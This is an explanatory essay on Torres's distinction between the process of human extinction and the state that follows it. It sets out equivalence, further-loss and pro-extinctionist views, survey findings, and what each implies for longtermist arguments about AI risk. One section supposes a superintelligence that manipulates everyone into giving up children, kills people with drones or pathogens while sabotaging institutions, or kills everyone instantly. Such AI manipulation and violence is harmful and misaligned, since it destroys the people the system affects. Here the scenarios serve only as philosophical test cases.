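# Torres on Why Human Extinction Would Be Bad: Equivalence Views and Further-Loss Views

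## What distinction does Torres draw?

Émile P. Torres, an American philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, distinguishes the process of dying out from the state that follows it. Most philosophers who write about human extinction think it would be bad, but they disagree about why. Torres sorts theories by whether they attribute the badness of extinction to the process alone or to the state as well.

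Torres (2024) set out this scheme at length in *Human Extinction*. Routledge released the book in July 2023 with a 2024 copyright date, so citations give either year. The first part is a history of the idea that humanity could end. The second covers what Torres calls existential ethics, the study of whether extinction would be good or bad, right or wrong. The field is young, since almost nobody in the West thought extinction was possible until the nineteenth century, partly because Christians expected eternal life to follow the end of the world.

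Much of the current debate is about longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* gives the example of such a loss through a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. Superintelligence, or ASI, is an artificial system far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Torres was a longtermist for about a decade and is now one of the view's fiercest critics. The same essay accuses them of misdescribing the view.

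### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

Going Extinct is the process or event by which humanity dies out, including whatever suffering and death it involves. Being Extinct is the state that follows, in which there are no more humans. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, compares the pair to dying and being dead. One person may fear the pain of dying but not dread no longer existing, while another may dread both and would not be consoled by a guarantee of a painless death.

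People can therefore agree that extinction would be bad but mean quite different things. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, imagines asking two people whether it would be bad if a pandemic caused our extinction. Both say yes. One is thinking only of the horrific suffering and the roughly eight billion lives cut short. The other also counts the vast number of future people who would never exist, and may think this is by far the worst part. The reply to this is that never existing harms nobody.

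Both kinds of view accept what Torres calls the consensus view (the "default view" in the book), that extinction is bad at least insofar as it causes suffering or involuntary early death. Someone who accepts this agrees that a plague that kills everyone is terrible, but may or may not think the empty planet afterwards is a further misfortune. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only insofar as it causes suffering or involuntary early death. They are called equivalence views because they treat the badness of extinction as equivalent to the badness of Going Extinct.

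If that is right, extinction poses no moral problem of its own. A catastrophe that kills everyone has the highest possible death toll, but people can describe everything bad about it in the terms they already use for wars and epidemics.

Equivalence theorists count suffering as well as deaths, and Torres thinks extinction could cause more suffering than the number of victims suggests. People in a disaster comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world. If they know that it is, they lose that comfort and may suffer despair and panic on top of the physical harm. Torres calls this the no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis and finds an early version in Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), whose narrator outlives everyone else in a pandemic and suffers partly from loneliness. Somebody who holds an equivalence view can therefore have very strong reasons to prevent extinction.

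The shortened version also hides what equivalence theorists accept. Suppose people everywhere freely decide not to have children. Everyone then alive lives out a full life, and eventually nobody is left. On an equivalence view nothing about this is bad, because there is nothing obviously bad about choosing not to procreate, and the choice doesn't become bad when enough people make it. ("Enough" need not be everyone: a birth rate that stays below replacement would do it in the end.)

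In this example, though, the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after them. David Benatar, a philosopher who holds that coming into existence is always a harm, worries enough about this to suggest that creating some new people might be justified so that extinction happens gradually. An equivalence theorist would have to count the last generation's suffering like any other, and so could call voluntary extinction "not bad" only if the final decades went tolerably well. Torres describes voluntary extinction without suffering as seemingly improbable.

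### Three positions on one graph

Further-loss theorists hold that Being Extinct is bad, in addition to anything bad about Going Extinct. They disagree widely about what would be lost: future happiness, unfinished projects such as a complete science, or the only known beings who can act for moral reasons. Pro-extinctionists hold that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, even if most ways of Going Extinct are wrong.

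Torres explains the differences in words and with a graph, but they can also be expressed as a sum. If G is the badness of Going Extinct, and S is the badness that Being Extinct adds compared with humanity continuing, then the badness of extinction is G + S. S is zero on an equivalence view, positive on a further-loss view, and negative on a pro-extinctionist view.

Torres's graph shows a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week, with the number of deaths on the horizontal axis and total badness on the vertical axis. For simplicity, each death adds the same amount of badness, so the line rises steadily, and nearly all parties agree about this part. They disagree about what happens when the deaths reach 100% of humanity. Equivalence theorists think the line levels off, because nobody remains for humanity's absence to harm. Pro-extinctionists think it drops, and further-loss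 theorists think it jumps by an amount that depends on how much they think is lost. Derek Parfit thought the step from 99% dead to 100% dead was far larger than the step from peace to 99% dead, and Torres remarks that the arrow for his view might have to run for miles above the page.

The graph could mislead in two ways. It shows only extinction by killing, so it omits the childless extinction, over which equivalence and further-loss theorists disagree most sharply. Its straight line is also hard to reconcile with the no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis. If knowing that everyone is about to die makes the dying worse, badness should rise faster as the death toll nears 100%, and an equivalence theorist could draw a steep curve there without giving Being Extinct any weight.

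Torres's wording on this point is not always consistent. In the abstract of the *Four Key Concepts* article, Torres writes that catastrophes that cause extinction differ from others in kind and not just in degree, which is the further-loss answer. In the body of the article, Torres treats the matter as a fundamental disagreement, and in the superintelligence article Torres sides with those who think the difference is only one of degree.

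The drop in the pro-extinctionist's line needs some explanation. Very few pro-extinctionists want everyone killed, though the label suggests it. Benatar distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second, brought about by people ceasing to have children. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, an environmentalist group, takes the same position on means. Torres finds some exceptions, such as the Gaia Liberation Front, which has urged a small group of radicals to release engineered pathogens. But most pro-extinctionists accept the consensus view and regard mass killing as a horror. They claim that what comes after extinction would be better. Some appeal to the suffering in human life, which they think is either built into existence or very great as things stand, and others to the damage humans do to the rest of nature. "Better" does not have to mean "good"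 here. The philosopher Simon Knutsson, for example, calls an empty world the best possible one but declines to call it good.

### Good or bad, right or wrong

So far the question has been whether extinction would be good or bad, which philosophers call an evaluative question. The deontic question is whether it would be right or wrong to cause extinction or let it happen. There are both evaluative and deontic equivalence views.

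Jan Narveson derives what people ought to do from what is good or bad. He is a person-affecting utilitarian, meaning he thinks an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. On this view, if nobody has children, the outcome isn't bad because there is nobody for whom it is worse. Narveson therefore concludes that people have no duty to keep the species going.

Contractualists reach a similar conclusion without adding up good and bad. In T. M. Scanlon's version, roughly, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied this to extinction in 2017. She argued that if a principle permitting extinction had no involuntary bad effects on people now alive, none of them would have grounds to reject it. Merely possible people cannot reject it either, so the resulting extinction would not be wrong on this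 view.

Further-loss views can also be deontic. Hans Jonas thought that humans, as the only creatures known to be capable of responsibility, have a duty not to destroy the future possibility of such life. The G + S formula doesn't fit any of these deontic theories well because it adds up badness, which contractualists, for example, don't do. Torres mostly keeps to the evaluative question for simplicity.

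### Three ways a superintelligence could end humanity

Torres tests the scheme on extinction by superintelligence. They don't expect it to happen, and say they are quite sceptical of the arguments that it will. The cases serve to hold the cause fixed while the manner of dying out changes. (They also assume that the machine is not itself a kind of successor that would count as "human".)

In one case, the system is so good at social manipulation that it convinces everyone of Benatar's argument that birth is always a net harm. People stop having children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. In another, it attacks with lethal drones or synthetic pathogens while sabotaging finance, farming and government, and the mass death and collapsing systems drive humanity extinct. In the last, it kills everyone instantly, painlessly and without warning.

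| How humanity ends | Equivalence view | Further-loss view |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion to stop having children | Not bad, if people choose freely | Very bad, though perhaps less so than a violent end |
| Violent killing | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Very bad, for those reasons and because of what Being Extinct adds |
| Instant, painless death | Very bad if death harms the person who dies; otherwise not bad | Very bad, whether or not death harms the person who dies |

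Both views hold that extinction by violence would be bad, and this is the case most people have in mind when they worry about AI. But many further-loss theorists would add that the deaths of eight billion people are a small part of the total loss.

Equivalence and further-loss theorists disagree about a case in which everyone is persuaded to stop having children. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, yet he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". An equivalence theorist would say that this refusal has no victim.

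But the equivalence verdict here depends on how the machine persuades people, and Torres moves rather quickly over this. The machine starts out with a "superpower" of manipulation, but by the time Torres gives the verdict, it is using "genuinely good philosophical arguments" and nobody is coerced. Suppose instead that it tricks everyone into childlessness, and they all live long, contented lives. Nobody suffers or dies early, so by the "only insofar as" formula nothing bad has happened, though most people would think something had. Torres also has a broader formula, on which the badness of extinction reduces to the details of Going Extinct, whatever they are, and deception could be one of those details. The broader version seems the better statement of the view, because it keeps the central claim that Being Extinct adds nothing, while allowing that Going Extinct can be bad in ways other than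 pain and early death.

Equivalence theorists can disagree about whether instant, painless extinction would be bad. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because when it comes we no longer exist, so a follower of his could find nothing bad in an end that nobody sees coming. Someone who thinks death harms people by depriving them of the life they would have had will call it a catastrophe for each of the eight billion people killed. Torres does not say how further-loss views would judge this case, but their definition implies that they would still count it as bad, because the future is lost whether the end is painless or violent.

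### Where Torres stands

Torres describes themself as an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications", who wants to prevent catastrophes because of the suffering and death they would cause. The qualifications are considerable. Torres writes that they are not a pro-extinctionist but are somewhat sympathetic to all three of the main arguments for pro-extinctionism (that existence is inherently bad, that the world as it stands is very bad, and that humans are wrecking the biosphere). They think suffering counts for more than happiness. They also sympathize with some further-loss views, including one they call "humanism", and say only that equivalence views "seem to be the most correct".

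This is hard to fit into the scheme, because Being Extinct can't add nothing, add something bad and be an improvement all at once. If Torres means that they are unsure which position is true and lean towards equivalence, there is no difficulty. If they mean that Being Extinct involves both losses and gains, then they hold an equivalence view only if the two cancel out, which is unlikely.

Accounts of Torres's *Human Extinction* from around its publication put Torres closer to pro-extinctionism. According to the publisher's description, the book argues that in most cases it would be very bad for humanity to die out, but that the result "might be, on balance, good". In terms of the distinction, Going Extinct would usually be terrible and Being Extinct might be an improvement, which is a tentative form of pro-extinctionism. Andrew Anthony's profile in *The Observer* in July 2023 called Torres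 a pro-extinctionist. Yet it also reported that Torres did not in practice wish to see or promote extinction, and thought it would not be inherently bad if it came about without violence, for example through falling birth rates. That position is milder than the label, and an equivalence theorist could accept it. Either Torres's view has changed since 2023, or the label was always a poor fit for someone who draws on all three positions.

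### Objections to the framework

A critic replying to the superintelligence article objects that Torres claims a "consensus" based on very few texts. The critic adds that Torres earlier called the same thing a "default" and gives no reason for the change beyond preference. The critic also finds no criterion for treating these three positions as the main ones. The article admittedly applies the framework more than it defends it. For the framework itself, Torres refers readers to the book and to a paper, "On the extinction of humanity", which they listed in 2025 as in press at the journal *Synthese*.

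The complaint about the consensus is fair. Torres supports the word by remarking that nearly everyone would agree, and offers no survey. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns observes that many philosophers take it for granted that extinction would be bad or wrong and go straight on to how to avoid it. That is some evidence of agreement, but the agreement is unexamined, and it doesn't show that they agree about the reason. A strict Epicurean would reject the part about early death. But the distinction doesn't depend on how many people accept the consensus view. An equivalence theorist needs only the view's content, as the complete list of what is bad about extinction.

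Other philosophers draw the same distinction without using Torres's terms. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that many people think the deaths of billions are not all that would be terrible about extinction. Billions of people will die in any case, many of them horribly and too soon, and the difference seems to be that others will survive them. He then asks why that should matter, which is a question about Being Extinct. Fanciullo also starts from a disagreement over what would make extinction so bad, and argues against those who think humanity itself has a special value beyond the welfare of future lives. In Torres's terms, this is a disagreement among further-loss theorists. Mantella (2026), who works from Torres's book, reviews arguments from further loss, unfinished business, cosmic significance and the suffering of the last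 generations. The argument from suffering concerns Going Extinct, and the other three concern Being Extinct.

The missing criterion is a more serious problem. For evaluative views, the sign of S is an obvious candidate, since whatever Being Extinct adds must make things worse, make them better or make no difference (unless the two states can't be compared at all). But that criterion sorts verdicts, while Torres presents the positions as families of theories, and the same theory can give different verdicts depending on what one expects of the future. Torres's leading example of a further-loss theory is a form of utilitarianism built on the Total View, according to which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total wellbeing. This theory yields a further loss only if future lives would be worth living on the whole. A utilitarian who accepts it but expects the future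 to hold more misery than happiness should conclude that Being Extinct would be better, and so belongs with the pro-extinctionists. Equivalence views don't depend on forecasts in this way, because on those views the quality of the lives that never happen doesn't affect the verdict.

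## Is anything bad about extinction beyond the suffering and deaths?

Equivalence theorists answer no, and their main argument is short:

1. A state of affairs is bad only if it is bad for someone.
2. Once humanity is extinct, there is no one for that state to be bad for.
3. So Being Extinct is not bad.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks Being Extinct adds something bad has to reject one of them. Most further-loss theorists deny that a state must be bad for someone in order to be bad. A few instead argue that Being Extinct is bad for someone, either the people who would never exist or the dead.

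### Two routes to the equivalence view

Narveson reached the argument while defending utilitarianism. Critics had objected that utilitarianism implies a duty to have children whenever those children would be happy. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) replied that this is much less clear if the goal is the greatest happiness of the greatest number, as Bentham and Mill intended, rather than the largest possible total. Asking how happy someone is assumes that the person exists, so the happiness a child would have is no reason in itself to have the child. The misery a child would have is a reason not to, because if the child is born, an actual person will be miserable.

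Narveson later said that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005) calls this the intuition of neutrality and thinks it is our most common intuition on the subject, though he eventually rejects it. Ordinary policy seems to fit it. When governments decide what safer roads are worth, they count the lives saved but ignore the wellbeing of those people's descendants, which would be far larger. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) offer another explanation, that we know too little about those descendants to have any idea how to count them.

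Contractualists reach the equivalence view by asking who could object. Scanlon allows only individuals' own reasons for rejecting a principle, not appeals to impersonal value, such as the thought that the universe is better with art in it. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns considers whether extinction would be wrong because it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, or cause psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two reasons. The loss of civilisation is an impersonal matter, and if people follow a principle that lets them not create someone, that person never exists to bear any burden from it. She adds that existence is a precondition of having interests, not an interest itself.

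Torres's no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis is that the trauma of knowing everything is ending makes the end worse. According to Torres, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many of us would become despondent and emotionally detached from much of what gives our lives value. An equivalence theorist can therefore rank a catastrophe that kills everyone as the worst of all, because of the despair it causes as well as its death toll.

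But that ranking depends on the details. A sudden end without warning would cause no such despair. And if a slow famine killed 99% of humanity and left the rest in misery for centuries, it could easily involve more suffering than a quick death for everyone. An equivalence theorist should then say that the famine was worse, even though humanity survived.

### The future as a loss

Equivalence theorists leave out the happiness that future people would have had, which Sidgwick counted in his remark about a universal refusal to have children. He judged outcomes from what he called "the point of view of the universe", from which everyone's happiness counts, no matter when they live. One person's celibacy makes almost no difference to the total, but if everyone were celibate, human happiness would eventually end.

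Parfit made the same point with three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He expected most people to think that the difference between the first two is greater than the difference between the last two. With eight billion people alive, the first difference is 7.92 billion deaths and the second is 80 million. Parfit thought the second difference was greater because survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, and humanity might then continue for a very long time.

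Let D be the badness of the deaths of everyone now alive, and F the value of the future that survivors would make possible. If we ignore what is lost while humanity recovers, the step from peace to 99% dead has a badness of 0.99D, and the step from 99% to 100% has a badness of 0.01D + F. Parfit is right that the second step is worse whenever F is greater than 0.98D. If future lives count as much as present ones, a few more generations of good lives would probably be enough, so his claim doesn't require trillions of people in space. An equivalence view leaves out F, which makes the first step ninety-nine times as bad as the second.

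The Total View gives F its value by adding up the wellbeing of everyone who would ever live. A well-known objection is that it implies what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of people with wonderful lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Some philosophers still think that happy lives must count for something. In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer finds no adequate defence of the idea that adding miserable people is bad while adding happy people is not good. He concludes that we have about as much reason to create trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

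### Losses other than wellbeing

Many further-loss theorists care about something other than total well-being. The "unfinished business" argument, for example, is about projects that take many generations, and it implies that extinction would be worse at some times than at others. If humanity ever finished these projects, the argument would give no reason for humanity to continue.

Toby Ord, a longtermist philosopher, argues that humans may have cosmic significance because we may be the only moral agents there will ever be. The argument is weaker if there are other moral agents elsewhere. Jonas similarly called humans "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world", so that morality would disappear with us. An equivalence theorist will ask why that matters if nobody is left to be treated well or badly.

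Scheffler thinks that valuing something is closely tied to wanting it to last, and extinction would end singing, friendship, jokes and every other human practice that people value. This explains well why the prospect appals us now. It is less clear that it makes the later state of being extinct bad, since an equivalence theorist can count the dismay as part of Going Extinct. But Scheffler also holds that humanity is valuable in itself, which gives us reasons, independent of our attachments, to extend the chain of generations.

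Johann Frick has a related view. He thinks humanity has "final" value, meaning value for its own sake, as a great work of art or a natural wonder does. Anyone who responds properly to this value, he thinks, will be disposed to preserve humanity. Yet he agrees with Narveson about happy people, and *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) defends the claim that we have no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living. So neutrality about happy lives is not enough to make someone an equivalence theorist, who must also deny that anything else lost at extinction matters apart from its effects on people.

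These arguments don't require a large population. A few million people could do science, act morally and keep up human culture, so someone can use these arguments to oppose extinction without wanting people to fill the galaxy.

### Can extinction wrong people who never exist?

Beard and Kaczmarek accept for the sake of argument that wrongs must be wrongs to someone, but argue that possible people can still have claims. They rely on a late paper by Parfit, which holds that existence can be good for a person without being *better* for them than never existing, since someone who never exists has no level of wellbeing to compare it with. Parfit proposed that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have. If humanity dies out, future people miss benefits they would have had, so extinction is in one way worse on Parfit's principle.

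Beard and Kaczmarek also think Finneron-Burns defines interests too narrowly. She argues that nobody bears the burden of not existing, but they reply that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. They consider the outcome in which the future people do exist and are glad of it. In their view, those people's reasons count against a principle under which they would never have lived.

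Beard and Kaczmarek answer the claim that existence is not an interest by considering terrible lives. If parents knowingly create a child whose life is worse than nothing, most people think the child can complain, even though she would have had no interests if she had never existed. The kind of life she has is therefore what matters. If a terrible life can count against creating someone, Beard and Kaczmarek see no reason why a good life can't count in favour.

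Bennett (1978) gives the reason in *On maximizing happiness*. Creating a miserable person is wrong because an actual person will then suffer misery, whereas if we don't create a happy person, no actual person goes without anything. I think the disagreement depends on whether a benefit can give us a reason when nobody will ever lack it. Beard and Kaczmarek show that a contractualist may say it can, but they admit that none of their arguments would force a contractualist to say so.

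Finneron-Burns objects that if everyone who never exists could complain, almost any act would be wrong, since almost anything we do prevents someone's birth. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that the benefit of coming into existence can count for less than benefits to people who exist anyway. But contractualists weigh objections one person at a time, without adding them together, so a weak claim would still be weak even if trillions of possible people held it. Beard and Kaczmarek's proposal therefore gives contractualists a further loss, but one far smaller than the loss Parfit had in mind.

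Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong past generations. Those generations gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, and extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that this argument assumes, without support, that there are "existential benefits", the benefits of coming into existence, and that they are important. If so, the argument relies on the same disputed claim as the argument that extinction would be bad for the unborn.

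### If good lives don't count, do bad ones?

Equivalence theorists who follow Narveson face a puzzle because most of them accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have strong moral reason not to create a life that would be worse than nothing, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be good. Nils Holtug imagines the last few people on Earth deciding whether to have children. Among the billions of descendants they could have, a few would surely be miserable. Under the asymmetry, that misery is a reason not to have children, and the happiness of the other descendants does nothing to offset it. It therefore seems that humanity should die out, which would make the equivalence view a pro-extinctionist one.

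Mogensen argues that this doesn't follow, because it assumes that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad. He gives an example with three people, in which the numbers stand for lifetime wellbeing and a life below zero is not worth living:

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| Two modest lives added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
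| One bad life and one good life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Adding two modest lives is neutral, so a world with Afryea alone is not better than one where Beom-seok and Csaba also exist and have modest lives. But an outcome where Beom-seok's life is bad and Csaba's is good is plausibly better than the one where both are modest, since the same people exist and Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. Afryea alone therefore can't be better than the outcome with the bad life, or it would also be better than the outcome with two modest lives. The good life has cancelled the bad one, though adding a good life was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

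This lets equivalence theorists escape Holtug's argument, at least when the bad lives are few, but they then can't say that a world with extra happy people is exactly as good as one without them. Suppose Afryea's wellbeing is 5 in every case. If adding Beom-seok at 5 makes a world exactly as good as Afryea alone, and adding him at 6 does too, then those two worlds must be equally good, which is absurd because Beom-seok is better off in one of them. "Neutral" must therefore mean that the worlds are not equally good, but neither is better. So an equivalence theorist who relies on neutrality can say that Being Extinct is no worse than continuing, but not that S, the badness it adds, is exactly zero.

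Greedy neutrality is also a problem for Frick. If extra happy lives can cancel something bad, they can also cancel something good. Mogensen points out that they might cancel the value of a continued human presence, in which case extinction would not be worse than survival even if every future life were well worth living.

### Doubts about the further loss

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against humanity's special value using a series of possible futures. If every future life is barely worth living, survival is presumably better than extinction. If every future life is just bad enough not to be worth living, Fanciullo expects even people who believe in humanity's special value to prefer extinction. We can turn the first future into the second by changing one life at a time, so at some point survival must stop being better than extinction.

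If survival becomes worse than extinction as soon as total welfare drops below zero, humanity's special value amounts to less than the difference between two barely distinguishable lives. If it happens later, Fanciullo sees no principled way to say where. He also doesn't think it helps to call some of the futures "imprecisely equal" to extinction, as one might say that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius although they were not exactly equal. Survival would still have to become definitely worse than extinction at some point, and any choice of that point looks arbitrary.

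The argument works well against anyone who says that humanity's value vanishes once total welfare is negative. It is weaker against someone who weighs the two values against each other. People who care about both liberty and safety can't say exactly how much of one is worth how much of the other, but that doesn't show that only one of them matters. The argument also doesn't help equivalence theorists, because Fanciullo still counts the future welfare that extinction would prevent as a loss.

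If welfare is all that counts, though, the further loss depends on how the future would go. At the end of the last book published in his lifetime, Parfit concluded only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Ord's hopeful account likewise describes humanity's potential rather than predicting its future. The philosopher Todd May thinks we should take seriously the idea that extinction would be desirable, because humans torment so many animals and will probably continue to do so. Anyone who counts all wellbeing has to include that of animals. Someone who believes humanity has special value could accept a future that was slightly bad overall, but not a horrific one.

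### What the public thinks

Parfit's guess about most people was right. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible, and dropped his references to peace and nuclear war. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which difference was greater. The table gives the share who chose the difference between 80% and 100%, which the researchers call finding extinction "uniquely bad". The participants were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students, divided among the versions of the question.

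| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

All the increases over the basic version were statistically significant except the American result for sterilisation. The researchers also recruited 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. In that group, 24 of the 28 who qualified on the basic version found extinction uniquely bad, as did 35 of the 37 who qualified on the version with a wonderful future.

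The basic result supports equivalence views less than it first appears to, because the question is about how large the further loss is, not whether there is one. In the notation used above, the step from 80% to 100% is worse only if F is greater than 0.6D. Someone who thought that losing the future was half as bad as the deaths of everyone alive would still answer with the majority.

Schubert and colleagues warn that the basic answers may not be people's considered views. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and the researchers suggest that more people might do so if they thought about it carefully. They may be right, but the reminder drew attention only to the long-term losses from extinction. A reminder that nobody would be there to miss the future might have made fewer people find extinction uniquely bad. The version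 with a wonderful future also mentioned the loss of all human knowledge and culture, so its results don't show whether people cared about the happiness or the culture.

In more recent surveys, reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked about extinction more directly. They found that 66% and 69% of participants in two American samples, and 70% in a Chinese one, thought extinction within the next century would be bad. Between 21% and 27% thought it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons American participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. On average, these participants thought even painless extinction would be bad.

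Many people do seem to believe in a further loss, and an equivalence theorist needs to explain why they are mistaken. But a widely shared intuition can still be false, and these intuitions change a good deal with the wording of the question. Even a painless extinction may involve eight billion early deaths, so a better test would be a case where everyone chose not to have children and the last generation lived contentedly. The only thing left to object to would then be the absence of people.

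## How do the two views change the longtermist case about AI risk?

The best-known longtermist argument for reducing the risk from AI goes like this:

1. If humanity survives, the future could hold a vast number of good lives.
2. AI could cause human extinction, and then none of those people would exist.
3. Their absence would be an enormous loss, on top of the deaths of everyone now alive.
4. We can make this kind of extinction at least slightly less likely.
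5. So even a slight reduction in the risk does more good than most other things we could do.

Step 3 depends on a further-loss view. An equivalence theorist can accept steps 1, 2 and 4, and even be confident that the future would be wonderful, without having to accept the conclusion. The argument also assumes that we should rank actions by expected value, which weights how good or bad each outcome would be by its probability. So, as Torres points out, extinction can count as a very large risk even if it is very unlikely.

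### How many people the future could hold

Torres thinks the astronomer Carl Sagan was probably the first to estimate the number of future people. In 1983 Sagan assumed humanity would last another 10 million years, with a constant population and an average lifespan of 100 years, and arrived at 500 trillion. That means five billion people alive at any one time, so the estimate doesn't depend on new technology or on leaving Earth.

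Torres also reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's figure of at least 10^58. To reach this figure, Bostrom assumes that our descendants spread through the universe and build planet-sized computers, powered by structures that capture the energy of whole stars. The computers would run simulated worlds full of digital people.

With numbers like these, the people now alive hardly affect the total. Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage wrote in 2013 that billions of painful deaths would be very bad, but that the worst thing about extinction is "that there would be no future generations". (Torres notes that Singer seems to have moved away from longtermism since.)

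According to Torres, Beckstead's dissertation that year argued that, other things being equal, we should put saving lives in rich countries ahead of saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries are better placed to protect the long-term future. Torres infers from this that caring for individual patients matters only insofar as it helps humanity fulfil its long-term potential. That inference goes too far, because on the Total View a present life counts as much as a future one, so saving a patient does real good. But there are so many possible future lives that effects on present lives rarely determine which action is best.

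### Choosing between two projects

Suppose a donor can fund only one of two equally expensive projects. Project A reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would kill half of the world's 8.2 billion people, after which humanity would fully recover. Project B reduces the risk of extinction, but by much less. In the table, each lost future life counts as one death.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
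| Deaths in the catastrophe | 4.1 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Cut in its probability | 1 percentage point | 0.01 percentage points |
| Expected lives saved, equivalence view | 41 million | 820,000 |
| Expected lives saved, with Sagan's future people | 41 million | about 50 billion |

On an equivalence view, A is fifty times better than B. On a further-loss view, B is more than a thousand times better than A if we use Sagan's figure, and better by a far larger margin if we use Bostrom's.

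But a further-loss theorist doesn't have to choose B. If L is the further loss, measured in lives, B is better only when 0.0001 × (8.2 billion + L) is greater than 41 million, so L must be more than about 402 billion lives, or 49 times the number of people now alive. If the population stayed at 8.2 billion and people lived for 100 years, reaching that number of lives would take about 4,900 years.

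Someone could therefore think that losing the future would be ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, and still fund A. This person would still accept Parfit's claim about the last 1% of deaths, which requires a further loss only about as large as the deaths of everyone alive. Many of the losses that don't depend on total wellbeing, such as unfinished science or the value of humanity itself, have not been quantified. Their defenders would have to say how many present deaths would be as bad as these losses before anyone could tell which project their view supports.

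Equivalence theorists do not object to B itself. They would prefer B if it cut the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point, because it would then save more people who are alive now.

### If we don't know which view is right

Few people can be certain about any of this. One way to handle moral uncertainty is to treat it like uncertainty about facts and weight each theory's implications by how likely we think the theory is to be true. Mogensen describes this as arguably the dominant approach among philosophers who think moral uncertainty should affect our choices, at least where we can compare amounts of value across theories.

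Suppose the donor is almost sure that an equivalence view is right, but has a small credence (degree of belief) p that extinction would involve a loss of 500 trillion lives. B is then worth 0.0001 × (8.2 billion + p × 500 trillion) lives, which exceeds A's 41 million once p is above about 0.08%. A donor who is 99.9% sure of the equivalence view should therefore fund B, and in practice will act like a longtermist.

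This calculation assumes that a life has the same value on both theories' scales. That seems natural here because both theories count the deaths of living people, so we can use one such death as the common unit. But contractualists have no such scale, and equivalence theorists who rely on neutrality about happy lives can't simply represent that neutrality as a zero in the formula.

Another way to set the exchange rate is to rescale the theories so that the values they assign to the available options have the same variance. Mogensen discusses this proposal, which William MacAskill and colleagues make for theories that lack a common unit. It aims to give theories equal influence when we are equally confident in them. In a choice between two options, rescaling makes the difference in value between them the same size on every theory. The donor should then follow whichever view they find more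 likely, so a credence of 0.08% would not affect the choice. Someone who thinks the two views already share a unit can reply that no rescaling is needed.

Another objection is that a tiny credence in a moral theory shouldn't decide what we do just because the theory implies enormous stakes. With Bostrom's 10^58 lives, a credence of about 4 in 10^47 would be enough to favour B. Nobody can tell whether their credence in a moral theory is above or below that, and a donor who followed the calculation could end up ignoring almost certain benefits to living people. Philosophers often call letting such tiny credences decide "fanaticism".

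The objection is weaker against Sagan's figure. Figures in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* put an American's chance of dying in a car accident over a decade at about 0.1%, and people sensibly wear seat belts. But a seat belt is very likely to help if there is a crash, whereas project B has only a 0.01% chance of preventing extinction. The chance that it prevents extinction and that the loss is as large as Sagan's figure is about one in 12 million.

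A donor should also consider small credences on the other side. If they give 0.08% to the view that the future would contain as much misery as Sagan's future would contain happiness, the two cancel out and A is again the better choice. The choice depends on how much more likely they think a huge loss is than a huge gain, and it is harder to be sure of that difference than to be sure that a huge loss is possible.

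### The case from people now alive

The disagreement matters much less if AI is likely to kill everyone soon. On an equivalence view, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Torres adds that we are bad at grasping deaths on this scale, since we hardly notice one more death when the total is already in the millions. Equivalence theorists can therefore think that most people underrate even the badness of the deaths themselves, which both views recognize.

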